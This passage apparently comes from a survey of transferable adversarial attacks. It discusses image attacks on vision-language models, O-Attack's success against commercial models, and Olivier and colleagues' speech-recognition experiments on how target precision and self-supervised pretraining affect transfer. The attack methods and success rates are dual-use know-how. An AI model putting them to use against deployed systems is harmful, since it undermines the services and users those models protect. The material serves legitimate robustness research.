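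Untargeted attacks on vision-language models often try to stop a model from matching a picture with its caption. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) found that momentum improved transfer in this task. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) found that removing past gradient directions lowered the success of the image attack from 13.9% to 11.6% when the model searched for captions, and from 18.7% to 16.6% when it searched for pictures. Removing the image alterations as well lowered the rates to 5.3% and 9.1%. When removed in this order, the alterations contributed about three times as much as the past gradients.

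Nie and colleagues aim for consistency in the result instead of the gradient. Their O-Attack rewards a high average similarity to the target and penalises differences in similarity between surrogates and between altered copies. Similarities of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore score higher than 0.8 and 0.2, which have the same average. O-Attack averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack with the same surrogates. It also uses more of the surrogates' layers and randomly switches off parts of them, so the overall gain doesn't show how much the penalty contributes.

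### How precise a target is

Speech recognition has far more possible outputs than image classification. A vocabulary of 170,000 words allows about $10^{26}$ five-word sequences. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) proposed that transfer falls as the target becomes more precise, and tested this from both directions.

The paper first made targets on CIFAR-10 more precise by having the attack choose the top $k$ labels in order, for example "car", then "bird", then "frog", rather than only the top one. There are 10 possible targets for $k = 1$ and 720 for $k = 3$. Transfer fell from above 30% at $k = 1$ to about 10% as $k$ grew, while white-box success stayed above 95%. The paper treats 10% as the rate of random guessing. That makes sense only if the score is the share of positions that match, because a random guess would get all three labels in the right order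 only once in 720 attempts.

They then made a speech target less precise, so that the attack only had to make the transcription begin with "But". This attack transferred among five small speech models 18% of the time on average. In earlier work, attacks that targeted a complete sentence transferred 0% of the time. The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because the earlier work used different models.

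Models with self-supervised pretraining are an exception. They first learn from unlabelled recordings, for instance by predicting hidden parts of the sound, and then learn to transcribe. Olivier and colleagues built full-sentence attacks on these models and tested the attacks on 12 others. They scored words rather than whole sentences. A targeted rate of 50% means that roughly half the words matched the attacker's sentence, and an untargeted rate of 100% means that there were at least as many errors as words in the true sentence.

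| Victim models | Targeted (%) | Untargeted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on recordings similar to the surrogates' | 50–81 | 100 |
| Two pretrained on other or additional recordings | 20–22 | 100 |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8 | 63–91 |

The first two groups have nearly the same untargeted rate, but their targeted rates differ. Lower accuracy doesn't explain why models without pretraining resist the attacks. Pretrained models that had learned to transcribe from only one or ten hours of labelled speech were about as inaccurate or worse, yet attacks from other pretrained models still reached 37% to 43% of the target's characters.

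Olivier and colleagues propose that a more precise target depends on more features, so the surrogate and victim must share more of them. A model can learn to transcribe speech from many different subsets of features. Predicting the sound itself requires more features, so two self-supervised models should have more in common. They didn't measure this overlap, but their explanation fits the results for slightly robust ImageNet surrogates, which shared more features with their victims and produced better targeted transfer.

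The attack needed both pretraining and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogate at each step. In the plotted example, the attack without dropout succeeded faster on the surrogate but lost its effect on the other models. Dropout probably keeps the attack from relying on one fixed version of the surrogate, much as altering the images does in attacks on classifiers.

These experiments suggest treating untargeted and targeted attacks as points on a scale. Any attack can be written as the condition $f(x') \in S$, where $S$ is the set of outputs the attacker will accept. An untargeted ImageNet attack accepts 999 labels and a targeted one accepts a single label. The speech attack that adds "But" lies in between, since it fixes one word and leaves the rest open. Shrinking $S$ can never raise the success rate on the same images, so some decline is expected. The CIFAR-10 result is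 more informative, because making the attack's goal more precise hardly affected white-box success but nearly eliminated transfer.

Difficulty depends not only on the size of $S$ but also on how far the nearest acceptable output is from the original one, and on whether the surrogate and victim share the features that lead there. For example, a target label that the model already ranks second is nearly as easy to reach as any wrong label, even though $S$ contains only that label. Olivier and colleagues varied the target but not the gradient method, so their results don't show at what precision momentum stops being enough.
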